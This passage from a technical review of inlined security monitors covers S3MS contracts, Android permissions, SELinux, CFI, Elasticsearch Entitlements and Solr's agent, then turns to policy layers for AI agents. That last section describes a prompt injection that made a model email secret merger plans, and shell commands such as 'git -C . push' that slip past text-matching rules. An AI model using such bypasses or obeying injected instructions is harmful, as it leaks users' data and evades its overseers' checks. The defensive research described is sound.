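The European project S3MS (Security of Software and Services for Mobile Systems) used two documents, a contract and a policy. Desmet, Joosen and colleagues explain them in *Security by Contract on the .NET Platform* with the example of a tourist guide application for a phone. The guide's developer writes the contract, which states the most that the application will ever do, in this case use the navigation system and show a window. The phone holds the policy, which limits what any application may do, for example by forbidding it to use the network or files outside its own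 folder.

Before the guide runs, the phone compares the two documents. Each describes an automaton that accepts certain sequences of security-relevant events, and they match if

$$L(\text{contract}) \subseteq L(\text{policy})$$

where $L$ is the set of sequences that an automaton accepts. In other words, the policy must allow everything that the contract allows. The guide can then run unmodified and at full speed.

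The phone also needs evidence that the program keeps to its contract. This can be a trusted third party's signature or a proof from the developer.

If an application has no contract, or a contract that allows too much, the phone inlines a monitor that enforces the phone's policy. Desmet and colleagues call support for applications without contracts "a make-or-break feature", because existing applications had none. S3MS therefore needed inlined monitors mainly for programs whose authors had not cooperated.

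Desmet and colleagues expected a lead developer or technical analyst to write the contract, because it requires knowing the application well. Phone operators or companies might publish templates. Sources differ on who would write the policy. Desmet and colleagues say the device's owner defines it, but they expected operators and large companies to write policies centrally and distribute them, since most users lack the skills. The aim listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, is to allow "a network operator and a user" to decide what an application may do.

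In *Nomadic devices, the freedom to compute* (2008), the project's coordinator, Fabio Massacci, said that operators, developers and users did not all need to agree. An operator could watch for applications that broke its policies, while users could make their own arrangements with an application's provider. This flexibility leaves open who is responsible if an operator's policy mistakenly blocks a game that a customer has paid for.

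Operators had a reason to take part. According to Massacci, they were reluctant to allow other companies' software on phones without certification, which was slow and expensive. Contracts would make certification cheaper and bring in new business.

The project took some steps towards a product. It showed a prototype to companies in December 2007 and planned to finish the final version in February 2008. France Télécom, one of the partners, was completing a report on commercial use, and the project was trying to register "security-by-contract" as a trademark. Martinelli, Massacci and colleagues describe a version for Java that ran on a real smartphone, the HTC Universal.

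After that, the idea seems to have continued only as research, and no phone is known to have gone on sale with the system. The project's members published *Security-by-Contract (SxC) for Software and Services of Mobile Systems* (Dragoni, Martinelli and colleagues, 2009) as a book chapter. Later, *Security-by-Contract-with-Trust for Mobile Devices* applied the idea to app stores, and a paper by Rasori, Mori and colleagues applied it to smart homes.

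Bad timing may partly explain why the S3MS partners took the system no further. They had expected operators to write most of the policies, but control over phone applications began to move from operators to Apple and Google in 2008, when both companies opened app stores. This is an inference from the dates, since the partners don't seem to have given their reasons publicly.

### Android users as policy owners

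Early versions of Android had something like S3MS's contract but no written policy to compare it with. A developer listed the permissions that an application required. Users saw the list before installing the application and, in effect, had to apply their own policy when deciding whether to accept the whole list or cancel.

In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied how well this worked. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in person. The interviewers did not reveal that they were security researchers until the end. They asked each person to find and install an application for shopping coupons, and recorded whether the person looked at the permissions.

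| What Felt and colleagues measured | Survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at permissions during an installation | 17.5% of 308, by their own account | 4 of 24 |
| Did not know that the installation page listed permissions | Not asked | 10 of 24 |
| Understood permissions | 8 of 302 answered all three questions correctly | On average, 39% of explanations were correct |
| Had ever rejected an application over its permissions | 57% of 307, by their own account | 5 of 25 could give details |

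The survey counted an answer as correct only if it included every right choice and no wrong one, although 53% of answers contained at least one right choice. But people also did badly in the interviews, where they explained the permissions of an application they used themselves. When asked whether that application could send text messages without their knowledge, only 9 of 25 were right, which is no better than guessing.

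One person who got it wrong had some experience developing for Android. He did not know whether sending texts required its own permission, so he guessed that other permissions on the list covered it. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and a user had to know which ones were missing from an application's list as well as which were on it. Anyone who writes a policy for a large programming interface has the same difficulty.

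Only 2 of the 25 noticed permissions, understood them reasonably well and had rejected an application because of them. Felt and colleagues say such people might protect others by writing reviews, since most users read reviews before installing. They also blame the warnings' design for part of the confusion. People took a heading such as "Services that cost you money" to mean that an application could charge their credit card. Better warnings would presumably have raised the scores, but these users only had to approve or reject a finished list of permissions, which is much easier than writing a policy.

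AppGuard, an inlined monitor for Android, gave users a task between those two. *Retrofitting Privacy Controls to Stock Android* (von Styp-Rekowsky, 2019) describes how it inserts checks into an installed application and then lets the user switch ready-made policies on and off. The researchers wrote nine policies, including ones that block access to the internet, the camera or the address book. They tried the address-book policy on an old version of Twitter's application, which had secretly uploaded users' contacts. The policy disabled the application's feature for finding friends, but users could still add friends by hand.

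von Styp-Rekowsky reports over a million downloads of the group's software, far more users than SASI, Naccio, PoET/PSLang or Polymer is known to have had. The number of downloads doesn't show how many people kept using it, and it is small next to the 2.5 billion people who used Android each month in 2019. Still, it suggests that some users will take charge of a policy if somebody else has done the writing. The nine policies also required little knowledge of any particular application, because they concerned resources that every Android application reaches in the same way.

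### Permission to rewrite someone else's program

One of AppGuard's test cases was a flashlight application that used the internet only to show advertisements. Blocking its internet access turned AppGuard into an ad blocker. The user lost nothing, but the developer would have lost income, so the two would have disagreed about whether the policy was right.

The law may also support the developer. Directive 2009/24, the European Union's law on software copyright, gives the copyright holder control over changes to a program. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Interference with the computer program at runtime* (2024) explains that this control covers all alterations, original or not. Inserting a monitor into a program's code looks like such an alteration.

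Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lets a lawful buyer alter a program without permission where this is necessary to use it for its intended purpose, including to correct errors, unless the contract has specific terms to the contrary. An administrator could argue that a company can't safely use a program without a monitor. That argument would be harder to make for a policy that blocks something the developer intended, such as advertisements.

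German courts are considering a related question in a publisher's suit against the company behind AdBlock Plus, an ad blocker that the publisher claims unlawfully altered its web pages. A Hamburg court rejected the claim, holding that the ad blocker affected only how the pages ran, not the program itself. In *Werbeblocker IV* (2025), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, overturned that decision and sent the case back. According to IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025), the judges could not rule out that copyright protects the bytecode a browser creates from a page and that the ad blocker interferes with it. The defences, including the one in Article 5, also remain open.

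The European Union's highest court had been more lenient in a case about software that changed Sony's console games. Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?* reports that the software did not infringe Sony's rights under the directive because it changed only the values of variables in the console's memory, not the games' code. A rewriter can't use this defence because it changes code.

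Backes, Bugiel and colleagues (2015) write in *Boxify* that having to modify and re-sign applications puts inlined monitors for Android "into a legal gray area". Their alternative, also called Boxify, runs the unmodified application inside another application that checks its requests. Three of the five researchers turned to this approach after working on AppGuard, a rewriter they had distributed to the public.

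Rewriting an Android app also cuts its user off from the developer's updates, because an update must carry the same signature as the installed version. Desmet and colleagues warn that inlining can introduce subtle bugs. They suggest that the developer could insert the monitor and test the result before release, which would leave responsibility with the person users already turn to for help. If a customer inserts the monitor instead, the developer might reasonably refuse to investigate a crash. There seems to be no documented case of a vendor withdrawing support over an inlined monitor, or of a court ruling against someone for using one. The legal risk may have discouraged companies from selling such tools, but there is little direct evidence of this.

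### Is unclear ownership just another name for cost?

If policies took no work to write, it would hardly matter who wrote them. Unclear ownership might therefore be the same obstacle to adoption as the effort of writing policies.

The two explanations come apart when many people could use the same policy. Suppose that a policy takes 200 hours to write and saves each of 1,000 organisations two hours. Together they would save 2,000 hours, so the policy is well worth writing, but no single organisation will spend 200 hours to save two. In general, if a policy costs $C$ and is worth $b$ to each of $n$ users, nobody writes it for their own use when

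$$b < C < nb$$

Nobody wrote the policy because no party both bore the cost and received enough of the benefit. If the total benefit $nb$ were smaller than the cost $C$, the cost alone would explain why nobody wrote it.

SELinux provides a test, because its policies take a lot of work but have a clear owner. SELinux is a part of the Linux kernel that labels every process and file and allows an access only if a rule in the policy grants it. The policy for a full Linux system contains tens of thousands of rules. Linux distributions, the organisations that package the kernel with thousands of programs for users, do most of the work on these policies.

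A distribution has everything it needs to own a policy. It builds the programs from source and decides where their files go, so it knows a good deal about what they do. Open-source licences let it change the programs, and it controls the default settings. It also has a reason to write and maintain a policy, because one policy serves all its users. When the policy wrongly blocks something, users report the bug to the distribution, which can fix it in the next update.

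Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, turned SELinux on by default in late 2004, and Red Hat's commercial version followed in 2005. On Android, where the platform vendor is the main owner, SELinux has reinforced the separation between applications since version 4.3, as Backes and colleagues note. Despite the heavy burden it imposes, SELinux thus ships in maintained products, is on by default, and protects people who never wrote a rule.

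Having a clear owner made a large SELinux policy possible, but that owner, Fedora, also saved work by covering less. After first trying a strict policy for the whole system, Fedora turned on a default policy that restricted only about a dozen network services and left most other programs alone. Many administrators still responded to wrongful denials by turning SELinux off.

An administrator who installs a commercial program on Fedora can write SELinux rules for it in the same language and with the same tools used for Fedora's own packages. Usually nobody does, and the program runs with few restrictions. This suggests that it matters who owns the policy, although the administrator of one company also has fewer users to spread the work over and often can't read the program's source code.

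Of the three things an owner needs, knowledge is the one most easily obtained with time or money. An administrator can observe the program for long enough or pay its author. But even a free policy is useless to someone without the authority to insert it. AppGuard's users, for example, could not rewrite the applications that came preinstalled on their phones, however simple the policy.

Unclear ownership can't explain every failure. The developers who turned on Java's Security Manager for their own applications and then granted every permission had the authority and most of the knowledge to write a real policy, but decided it was too much work. Naccio's short *LimitWrite* policy suited any program, so almost anyone could have owned it, yet there is no sign that people used it, probably because the benefit was too small. Elastic, which did write a policy for its own product, Elasticsearch,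 had the knowledge, the authority and customers who would benefit.

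## Where inlined checks did reach production

Several products in everyday use contain inserted checks, including Elasticsearch. Most of the others enforce a fixed property, such as staying inside a memory region, while Elasticsearch and two related search servers use programmable policies. If policy work, breakage, competition and unclear ownership kept inlined monitors out of production, the products that shipped should either have avoided these obstacles or had someone who could deal with them.

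### Software fault isolation

Software fault isolation (SFI) confines code to its own region of memory. Suppose the region is 16 megabytes long and starts at an address $b$ that is a multiple of $2^{24}$. Before every write, the rewriter inserts instructions that replace the target address $a$ with

$$a' = b + (a \bmod 2^{24})$$

Software fault isolation (SFI) inserts instructions before a write to keep its address inside a permitted region. They leave an address in the region unchanged and turn any other address into one inside it, without checking whether the write is legitimate. A program could still jump past these instructions, so SFI restricts jumps too. Google's Native Client divides code into 32-byte blocks and lets computed jumps land only at the start of a block. The inserted instructions share a block with the instruction they guard, so no jump can reach it without running them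 first.

Google shipped Native Client in its Chrome browser from 2011. Web developers compiled their programs with Google's tools, and Chrome refused any program that lacked the required checks. In 2017 Google announced that it would drop Native Client in favour of WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs that all the major browsers support. A browser translates a WebAssembly program into machine code that can access only the program's own memory. Since 2021, Mozilla has used the same technique on some of Firefox's libraries, so that a bug in the spelling checker, for example, can't corrupt the rest of the browser.

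The checks can be fairly slow. A research compiler described in *Strato* inserted checks to enforce both software fault isolation (SFI) and limits on jumps. These checks slowed a standard set of benchmarks by 20% on 32-bit x86 processors and 25% on 64-bit ones.

### Control-flow integrity in Android and Linux

Control-flow integrity (CFI) restricts where a program may jump. C programs often store a function's address in memory and later call whatever is at that address. Houy and Bartel, in *Twenty years later*, give the example of a login program that stores such an address right after the space for the password. An overlong password overwrites the address, so an attacker can choose what runs next. With CFI, the compiler uses argument and result types to work out which functions the call could legitimately reach. It inserts a check before the call that crashes the program if the stored address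 isn't one of those functions. Function returns need a separate defence, a shadow stack, which keeps a second copy of each return address.

Researchers proposed CFI in 2005, but most early versions were too slow to use. The two main open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM, gained it in 2014, and Android followed in 2018. Houy and Bartel wrote a tool that looks for the inserted instructions, and ran it on about 610,000 files from 102 versions of Android, Debian and Ubuntu. The table gives the share of files compiled from C or C++ that contain checks on calls:

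| System | Year | Files with checked calls |
|---|---|---|
| Android 9 (Google) | 2018 | 2.7% |
| Android 10 | 2019 | 7% |
| Android 11 | 2020 | 20.1% |
| Android 12 | 2021 | 26.8% |
| Android 13 | 2022 | 28.7% |
| Debian | 2022 | 0.22% |
| Ubuntu | 2022 | 0.08% |

The rise on Android was probably a little less steep than it looks, because in tests the tool missed 37% of the protected files in Android 9 but none in Android 13. The Linux figures may be mostly false positives. When Houy and Bartel ran the tool on Debian and Ubuntu releases from before LLVM's compiler offered CFI, it reported checks in 110 of 80,770 files, or 0.14%. All 110 were kernel modules, and most of the files the tool flagged in newer releases also belong to the kernel.

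Shadow stacks were slightly more common on Android, at 31.6% of files in Android 13. They don't require the compiler to work out valid destinations. LLVM's developers removed their shadow stack for x86 processors because an attacker could change the return address between the check and the return. Fixing this would have made programs unacceptably slow.

Samsung's phones had lower rates of CFI than Google's. Samsung adds about a third more files to Android, and Houy and Bartel found hardly any CFI in the added files. GrapheneOS, a version of Android that focuses on security, had rates no higher than Google's. It reuses at least 84% of Google's files, so its rates mostly reflect Google's decisions and are weak evidence for Houy and Bartel's suggestion that CFI may be too hard to deploy even for a security project.

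These figures stop in 2022. Houy and Bartel expected processors and safer programming languages to take over much of the work, and this has partly happened. Since 2023, Linux has supported shadow stacks that the processor maintains, which need no inserted checks.

### Ordinary code that breaks under control-flow integrity

Xu (2020), in *Native Software Security Hardening in the Real World*, investigated why the strongest forms of CFI remained hard to apply to large commercial products. The result was ConFIRM, a suite of 20 tests, each built around a feature of ordinary software that CFI has to handle without breaking it. Xu considers these features, which include exceptions and callbacks, the greatest barriers to wider adoption. A callback is a function whose address a program gives to other software, for example so that Windows can call it when the user clicks a button.

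Objects that pass between components cause a similar problem. When a Windows program opens the standard dialog for saving a file, it receives an object from Windows and calls that object's methods. Those methods are part of Windows, so a list of valid destinations based on the program alone omits them. A strict monitor would wrongly stop the program, while a lenient one would let such calls through unchecked. Xu's solution puts a checked stand-in between the program and the object, which slows execution by less than 1%.

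Google handles calls between components differently on Android. The compiler adds a function to each library that checks whether an address inside that library is a valid destination, and other components call this function before jumping to the address. This requires compiling both components with CFI, which Google can do because it builds most of the system.

According to Houy and Bartel, Google's engineers still had to extend and patch LLVM's version of CFI to stop programs from crashing. CFI rejects calls through a pointer of the wrong function type, which C tolerates, and some calls to assembly code fail too. Android's source code therefore lists which folders to compile with CFI and which files and functions to leave out.

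People write only those lists by hand, and the compiler derives the rest of the policy from each program's source code. The compiler's developers maintain the rewriter and learn about changes to the instruction set early. The compiler inserts the checks during each build, before code signing. Operating-system sandboxes aren't an alternative to CFI, because a jump inside a program never goes through the kernel.

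But CFI reached less than a third of Android's files in five years, and practically none of those in Debian and Ubuntu. Houy and Bartel partly blame divided responsibility, since on Linux turning CFI on is largely up to each program's developers. This can't be the whole explanation, because every Debian and Ubuntu file they checked had another compiler-provided protection, which lets the system load a program at a random address. Linux distributions evidently adopt such protections when they cause little trouble. Building a program with CFI takes far more memory and processing time, CFI can crash working software, and using GCC's version requires rebuilding the compiler first. Breakage can thus hold back inserted checks even when nobody has to write a policy.

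### How Elasticsearch's Entitlements work

Elasticsearch, a Java server for searching documents and logs, runs plugins from other developers in its own process. According to its release notes, Elastic built a mechanism called Entitlements to keep a level of protection similar to the Security Manager's, and switched to it permanently in version 9.0, released in 2025.

Entitlements is an inlined monitor with a programmable policy. As Elasticsearch starts, a Java agent installs what Elastic's *All Classes and Interfaces* calls an instrumenter, which injects the checks. Suppose that a plugin then calls the Java method that opens a network connection:

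1. The inserted check runs before the rest of the method.
2. It determines which Java module the calling code belongs to.
3. It looks up that module's rights in the policy.
4. If the module has the right to make network connections, the method continues. Otherwise the check raises a `NotEntitledException`, and the connection never opens.

A plugin's developer requests rights in a short file. In an example from Elastic's *Creating classic plugins*, a plugin creates its own threads and reaches the network through a library. The file has one entry for the plugin module, containing `manage_threads`, and one for the library module, containing `outbound_network` and a right to change the settings of encrypted web connections.

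Only the library gets permission to use the network, because its code opens the connection. Under the Security Manager, the plugin and any other code in the chain of calls would normally have needed that permission too. Elastic's rule avoids these extra permissions, so policies are shorter and easier to get right. But it also lets any code that can call the library use the network through it.

This separation works only for plugins divided into Java modules. A plugin without modules has to list all its rights under the single name `ALL-UNNAMED`, so its own code and all its libraries share those rights.

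Plugins can request only seven kinds of rights. Five are on/off switches, such as `manage_threads`. The other two name the files a plugin may use and the system properties it may change. Elastic's engineers decide which Java methods each right covers, much as the maintainer of Naccio's platform interface did. If they overlook a method, no policy covers it. Elastic also warns that a plugin with the right to load native code may be able to bypass the file and network checks.

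The agent starts through a method named `agentmain`, which Java uses for agents that attach to a program already running. Java's developers want to forbid this kind of loading by default. That change should be a minor problem for Elastic, which supplies a copy of Java and its startup options with Elasticsearch.

Entitlements is on by default in a maintained product that many companies rely on. SASI, Naccio, PoET/PSLang and Polymer seem never to have reached that level of adoption.

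### What Entitlements broke

Elastic's list of known issues describes three serious failures of Entitlements, all of them wrongful denials.

In version 9.0.0, users could not log in through Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage employees' accounts. Elastic's policy for its own security module had failed to give the library that contacts Active Directory the right to make network connections. Until a fix was ready, Elastic told administrators to add a setting containing a corrected policy in encoded form. The decoded policy is only a few lines long. It grants the library two rights and applies only to versions 8.18.0 and 9.0.0, so it presumably stops working after an upgrade.

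Elasticsearch could also fail to start on Windows. Windows treats `c:\elk` and `C:\ELK` as the same folder, but Entitlements compared paths case-sensitively. If an administrator had installed Elasticsearch in `C:\ELK` and started it by typing the lowercase name, the check refused access to Elasticsearch's own files, even though the policy granted it.

The third failure shows that a monitor can break a program by changing how it refuses a request. Elasticsearch can store backups in Google Cloud, using Google's library to log in. The library first looks for a credentials file in the user's home folder. If it finds none, it requests credentials from a service on Google's machines. Entitlements had never granted access to that file, but the library caught the resulting exception and moved on to the service, so nobody had reason to notice the missing grant.

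Then, in versions 9.2.8 and 9.3.3, Elastic changed the type of exception that Entitlements raises. `NotEntitledException` had been a subtype of `AccessControlException`, the old Security Manager exception that Google's library was written to catch. After the change, the library no longer caught the exception, and backups that used this way of logging in failed. Until Elastic fixed the problem in the next patch releases, 9.2.9 and 9.3.4, administrators could work around it by granting access to the folder that contains the credentials.

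Few policy owners are better placed to write a correct policy than Elastic, which wrote the program and whose build system can apply a plugin's policy during tests. Elastic still left out a grant that logins depended on. Its list of known issues also includes about twenty defects unrelated to Entitlements, so the monitor is only one of many sources of trouble. The list doesn't measure how well the policy stops attacks, because customers rarely notice the ones it misses.

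### Plugins and other companies' agents

Developers outside Elastic have had a harder time. eereiter, a user of Elastic's discussion forum, had a plugin in Clojure, which normally generates Java classes while the program runs and so needs a right called `create_class_loader`. The developer tried requesting the right in the plugin's policy file and then turning Entitlements off, but neither worked. The reply was that Entitlements is a security feature that nobody can disable, and that outside plugins can't have this right because it would let them load arbitrary code. The only option was to rework the plugin to avoid creating class loaders. SASI's policies had to ban dynamic class loading for the same reason.

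Another developer's policy file appeared correct. According to the forum post *Stable analysis plugin with native library fails entitlements in Elasticsearch 8.19.12*, the plugin needed to load native code, so the developer granted this right to `ALL-UNNAMED`. Elasticsearch accepted the grant and displayed its usual warning during installation. The plugin had worked in automated tests, but at the first request the monitor assigned the same code to a module called `synthetic.acme.analysis`, found no grant under that name, and the server shut down. When the developer put this name in the policy file, Elasticsearch would not start because no such module existed. The developer could not have fixed the problem in the policy file, because the part of Entitlements that reads the file and the part that enforces it used different names.

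Entitlements also interferes with other tools that run inside Elasticsearch. One administrator found that it blocked the network connections of a monitoring agent from Datadog. In the discussion, *How to Configure Trust/Entitlements for Datadog APM Java Agent on Elasticsearch 9.X*, another user replied with a warning from Elastic's documentation against attaching any third-party Java agent, because such agents can crash Elasticsearch or corrupt its data. A similar agent from Dynatrace began to fill another administrator's log with refusals after an upgrade from version 8.19.2 to 8.19.3, according to *Elasticsearch WARN message after upgrade 8.19.2 to 8.19.3*.

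Elastic's warning about agents would also apply to a company that wanted to use one to insert its own monitor into Elasticsearch, even though Elastic inserts checks of its own. Elastic has a good reason for the warning, since it would have to investigate crashes caused by code it didn't write. But a customer who wants a rule that Entitlements can't express has to go against Elastic's advice.

### Solr's agent

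Apache Solr, another search server written in Java, turned the Security Manager on by default in its 9.x versions, so its developers had to decide what to do without it. OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch, had already replaced the Security Manager with its own agent in version 3.0. In a 2026 proposal, Solr's developers planned to adapt that agent.

The plan is narrower than Entitlements. It restricts only file access, network connections, shutting down Java and starting other programs. Solr ships with a default policy in the Security Manager's file format, and administrators can add grants in a second file. To avoid breaking plugins, the agent by default logs forbidden actions but allows them, though administrators can choose to block them. The developers plan to make blocking the default in a later release. Until then, logs from ordinary installations can reveal missing grants. Administrators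 can also turn the agent off.

The project's developers disagreed about whether the agent was worth maintaining. One worried that it might improve security too little to justify the effort. Høydahl (2026), who led the work, replied that the Security Manager's limits on file access had spared Solr many published vulnerabilities. Without central checks, the developers would have to guard more than a hundred separate places in the code. Høydahl was willing to remove the agent if it ever took more work than the vulnerabilities it prevented would have.

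Høydahl submitted more than 5,000 lines of code on 27 May 2026, about two weeks after the planned start of the work. In the pull request, *SOLR-17767*, Høydahl states under the GitHub account janhoy (2026) that language models wrote and reviewed all of it. Building a rewriter now takes much less work than it did for the developers of SASI, especially with another project's agent to start from.

The corrections over the next few days show how easily such a monitor goes wrong. In an early version, the check on reading files did nothing. Grants meant for code from a particular folder never took effect because the agent compared the folder's address with class names. On Linux, the monitor used real paths, which did not match policy paths that went through symbolic links. Solr also failed to start on some Linux systems because the rewriter copies each check into Java's own methods, which can call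 a helper function only if it is public, and some helpers were not.

The published list of monitored methods has gaps as well. It includes Java's newer file interfaces but not `FileInputStream` or `RandomAccessFile`. Solr's own code has to use the newer interfaces, but plugins and libraries don't. The list also includes `System.exit` and `Runtime.halt` but not `Runtime.exit`, and it omits `DatagramSocket` for network connections. SASI's example policy missed some of the same routes in 1999. The gaps matter more if a plugin is hostile than if the agent's job is to limit the damage from bugs in known libraries.

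It is not clear whether the agent has reached users. The pull request was still open on 30 May 2026, and the proposal didn't specify which version of Solr 10 would include it. Apache Solr's *Solr™ News* (2026) announced version 10.1.0 on 27 October, but its summary of the release doesn't mention the agent. The same page reports that in November somebody demonstrated an attack on Solr through Java4Shell, a critical flaw in Java itself. Even if the agent was running, in its default mode it would have logged a forbidden action without stopping it.

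### The example that blocks `System.exit`

Elastic, OpenSearch and Solr each had to provide their own agent because Java's developers declined to supply a replacement. Mullan and Buckley write that Java's library maintainers were unwilling to support an arbitrary number of interception points forever, and suggest changing the source code, rewriting the compiled program before it runs, or using an agent.

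Their example is a complete inlined monitor in about two pages of code. Java runs the agent's `premain` method before the application starts, and this method registers a function that receives each class as Java loads it. The function skips Java's own classes. In the others, it finds calls to `System.exit` by looking for `invokestatic` instructions with the class name `java/lang/System`, the method name `exit` and the type `(I)V` (one integer argument and no result). It replaces each call with instructions that throw an exception with the message "System.exit not allowed".

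The agent would miss a call made through the method reference `System::exit`, just as SASI's example policy would miss a read made through `in::read`. Entitlements and Solr's agent avoid this by putting the check inside the library method, so it runs however the method is called.

Mullan and Buckley's agent also reads and writes compiled classes with the Class-File API, a new part of Java. Java's developers update this API along with the class-file format, so an agent built on it should need less repair after each release than SASI's rewriter would have. Whoever runs the application is still responsible for the policy.

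### One party behind the program, the policy and the rewriter

In Android, Elasticsearch and Solr, one party controls the program, the policy and the rewriter. Google builds most of Android, keeps the lists of exceptions and can patch the compiler. Elastic writes the server, its policy and its agent. Solr's developers borrowed their agent but keep their own copy.

This helps most when something breaks. A new grant was enough to fix Active Directory logins and Google Cloud backups, but accepting Windows paths in any letter case required changing the monitor. On Android, fixing a call through the wrong function type requires changing the program or adding an exception to Google's lists. An administrator who used a university's rewriter on another company's program could probably have fixed only the missing grants. Other fixes would have depended on the university and the company, neither of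 which had promised to support the combination.

Browsers are a partial exception, because a browser maker doesn't own the programs on web pages. But it can refuse to run a program that lacks the checks, or add them itself, which gives it an owner's authority. It also doesn't need to know anything about the program, because every program has to stay inside its own memory.

Controlling all three parts doesn't guarantee a good policy. Many Java developers who turned on the Security Manager for their own applications granted every permission. Unlike most of those applications, search servers have many customers who benefit from the same policy. The servers had also already worked with the Security Manager, so some of the decisions about what to restrict had been made. SASI's version of the Security Manager was short for a similar reason.

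Elastic adopted inlined checks even though sandboxes were available. It publishes Elasticsearch as a container image, and its Entitlements checks run inside the container too. The container limits the whole process, while Entitlements gives different rights to the server, its plugins and their libraries.

### Whether these are the monitors that researchers had in mind

SASI, Naccio and Polymer, which failed to catch on, let an organisation put its own rules into somebody else's program. Customers can't do this with CFI or Entitlements, so these products might seem to have little to do with those tools.

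Researchers drew a less sharp line between inlined reference monitors and SFI or CFI. SASI began as a generalisation of software fault isolation. *Strato* calls both SFI and CFI "low-level Inlined Reference Monitors", and Xu describes inlined monitors as the technology underlying CFI. Erlingsson, who built SASI, and Ligatti, who built Polymer, were two of the four people who wrote the 2005 paper that introduced CFI, and Erlingsson also helped bring it into GCC and LLVM. At least two of the field's leading researchers therefore saw their technique reach production, but only after they had replaced the programmable policy with a fixed one.

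Entitlements is closer to the original idea, because it has a separate policy file and restricts code that other people wrote. But its decisions depend only on the calling module, the operation and details such as a file's name, not on what the program did earlier. It therefore can't enforce "no message sent after a file is read", which needs just two states in SASI. Solr's agent can't either. A shadow stack records earlier events, but only to enforce one fixed rule about returns.

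The objection is therefore right about policies that depend on a program's history, which neither operating-system sandboxes nor the Security Manager's policy files could express. The cases show that vendors can insert checks into large programs and keep them working for years, but not that vendors could do the same with history-based policies, because none of these vendors tried. Elastic and Solr's developers set out to replace the Security Manager and did not need such policies to do so.

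## Policy effort and changing tools in agent policy layers

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using other software. An agent policy layer checks the actions that an agent proposes against a policy before they take effect. Neither Elastic nor Solr's developers let a policy depend on what a program had done earlier. People who restrict AI agents do write policies of this kind, because an e-mail that is harmless at the start of a task may give away a secret if the agent sends it after reading secret data.

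### Where a policy layer checks an agent

A language model only produces text, so a second program, the host, has to act on it. The host gives the model a list of tools, such as one for reading files. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The host runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from.

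Many hosts get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. According to *DADL* (2026), an MCP server supplies each tool's name, description and schema. The schema lists the tool's arguments and their types. MCP leaves authorization to each server, so a user who wants one policy for all of an agent's tools has to enforce it somewhere else, usually in the host.

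In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues do this with a monitor called FORGE. It wraps the function the host uses for every tool call. The wrapper holds each call until FORGE has checked it, then releases it or blocks it and sends the model the reason.

This arrangement avoids or reduces several old difficulties. A tool call names its tool, so FORGE doesn't have to work out which method will run, as a Java rewriter must when a program calls `OutputStream.write`. Nobody rewrites a compiled program, so there is no class-file format to keep up with and no signature to break. The model can't jump past a check because it doesn't execute instructions itself. Threads cause less trouble because the host decides when each tool call starts.

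### The read-then-send policy with three tools

Suppose an agent has two tools, `read_file` and `send_email`, and its policy is SASI's old example, "no message sent after a file is read":

| Proposed call | In state *start* | In state *noSnd* |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | Allow, and change to *noSnd* | Allow |
| `send_email` | Allow | Deny |

In Java, this policy missed reads into arrays, sends through general types and much else. In an agent policy layer, the policy only has to name two tools, because the agent has no other way to read a file or send a message.

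The policy still causes wrongful denials, because the agent could never read a report and e-mail a summary to a colleague. Palumbo and colleagues use a finer policy, written as five if-then rules in the language Datalog. It blocks an e-mail only if the message goes to an outsider and the agent's context contains both sensitive data and text from an untrusted source. Untrusted text matters because an attacker can hide instructions in a document, and the model may follow them.

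In their test, a file about another company ended with a fake system update containing a command to e-mail secret merger plans to an outside auditor. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, followed the command in all five trials when its only protection was a written instruction not to leak data. With FORGE, the plans never leaked, and the agent still completed a harmless e-mail task in every trial. Writing the policy did not require knowing a large interface, but somebody had to decide which files were sensitive, which were untrusted and which recipients were outsiders.

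A third tool, `run_command`, passes a line of text to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. `cat notes.txt` reads a file. `python3 job.py` may read, send or do both, depending on the script, which the agent may have written itself. `curl --json @notes.txt https://example.com` reads a file and sends its contents in one tool call, so the policy layer cannot change state between the two steps.

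If the policy doesn't cover `run_command`, it misses every read and send made through the shell. If it treats every command as one that might read a file and then send it, it has to forbid even the first command, so the agent can't use the shell at all. A ban on sending does little if it covers only the tool with "send" in its name. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, lists keeping a restriction's meaning the same across interfaces as an open issue.

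### Matching the text of a command

A policy layer can identify an agent's action by searching its command for certain words. Palumbo and colleagues did this for Copilot Chat, Microsoft's coding agent in the editor VS Code. Their policy stops the agent from publishing code until security scanners have passed every recent edit, and it detects publishing by searching the command for `git push`.

If the rule works as Palumbo and colleagues describe it, `git -C . push` gets past it, because the words `git push` don't appear in sequence. So does a script that runs the push. The rule would also block `echo "remember to git push"`, which only prints a reminder. Their claim that an attacker can't bypass these rules through hidden instructions holds for the part of the policy that tracks scans and edits, but not for the part that recognises a push.

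*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) examines the same weakness in Dogwood, Amazon's policy language for agents, whose rules can refer to earlier tool calls. In the paper's example, a user wants to keep the company inventory in `data/servers.csv` from leaving the machine. The agent copies it to `scratch/report.txt` and uploads the report. If the agent has a general shell tool, a Dogwood rule has to quote the copy command word for word, so the agent can avoid the rule by running `cat data/servers.csv > scratch/report.txt` instead.

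Separate tools for copying and writing files would help, but a rule must still trace where the uploaded file came from. If there are $m$ ways to copy a file and the policy should catch chains of up to $k$ copies, its author needs

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} m^j$$

patterns. Three ways of copying and chains of up to four copies make 120 patterns, and a fifth copy escapes them all. A single rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block a harmless status report. Sistla and colleagues wrote these rules to show the advantages of their own system, and Amazon's engineers might write better ones. Amazon's newer sandbox for Dogwood, which records the files that many commands read and write, already narrows the gap.

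### Running the command first

Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and two universities, doesn't try to understand a command from its text. It runs the command and decides afterwards whether the effects may stand:

1. The command runs in a disposable layer on top of the real file system, which collects all changes to files. A local proxy holds outgoing network requests.
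2. A tracing tool records the command's system calls. From these, Tether works out which files each process read and where the data could have gone, including through pipes to other processes.
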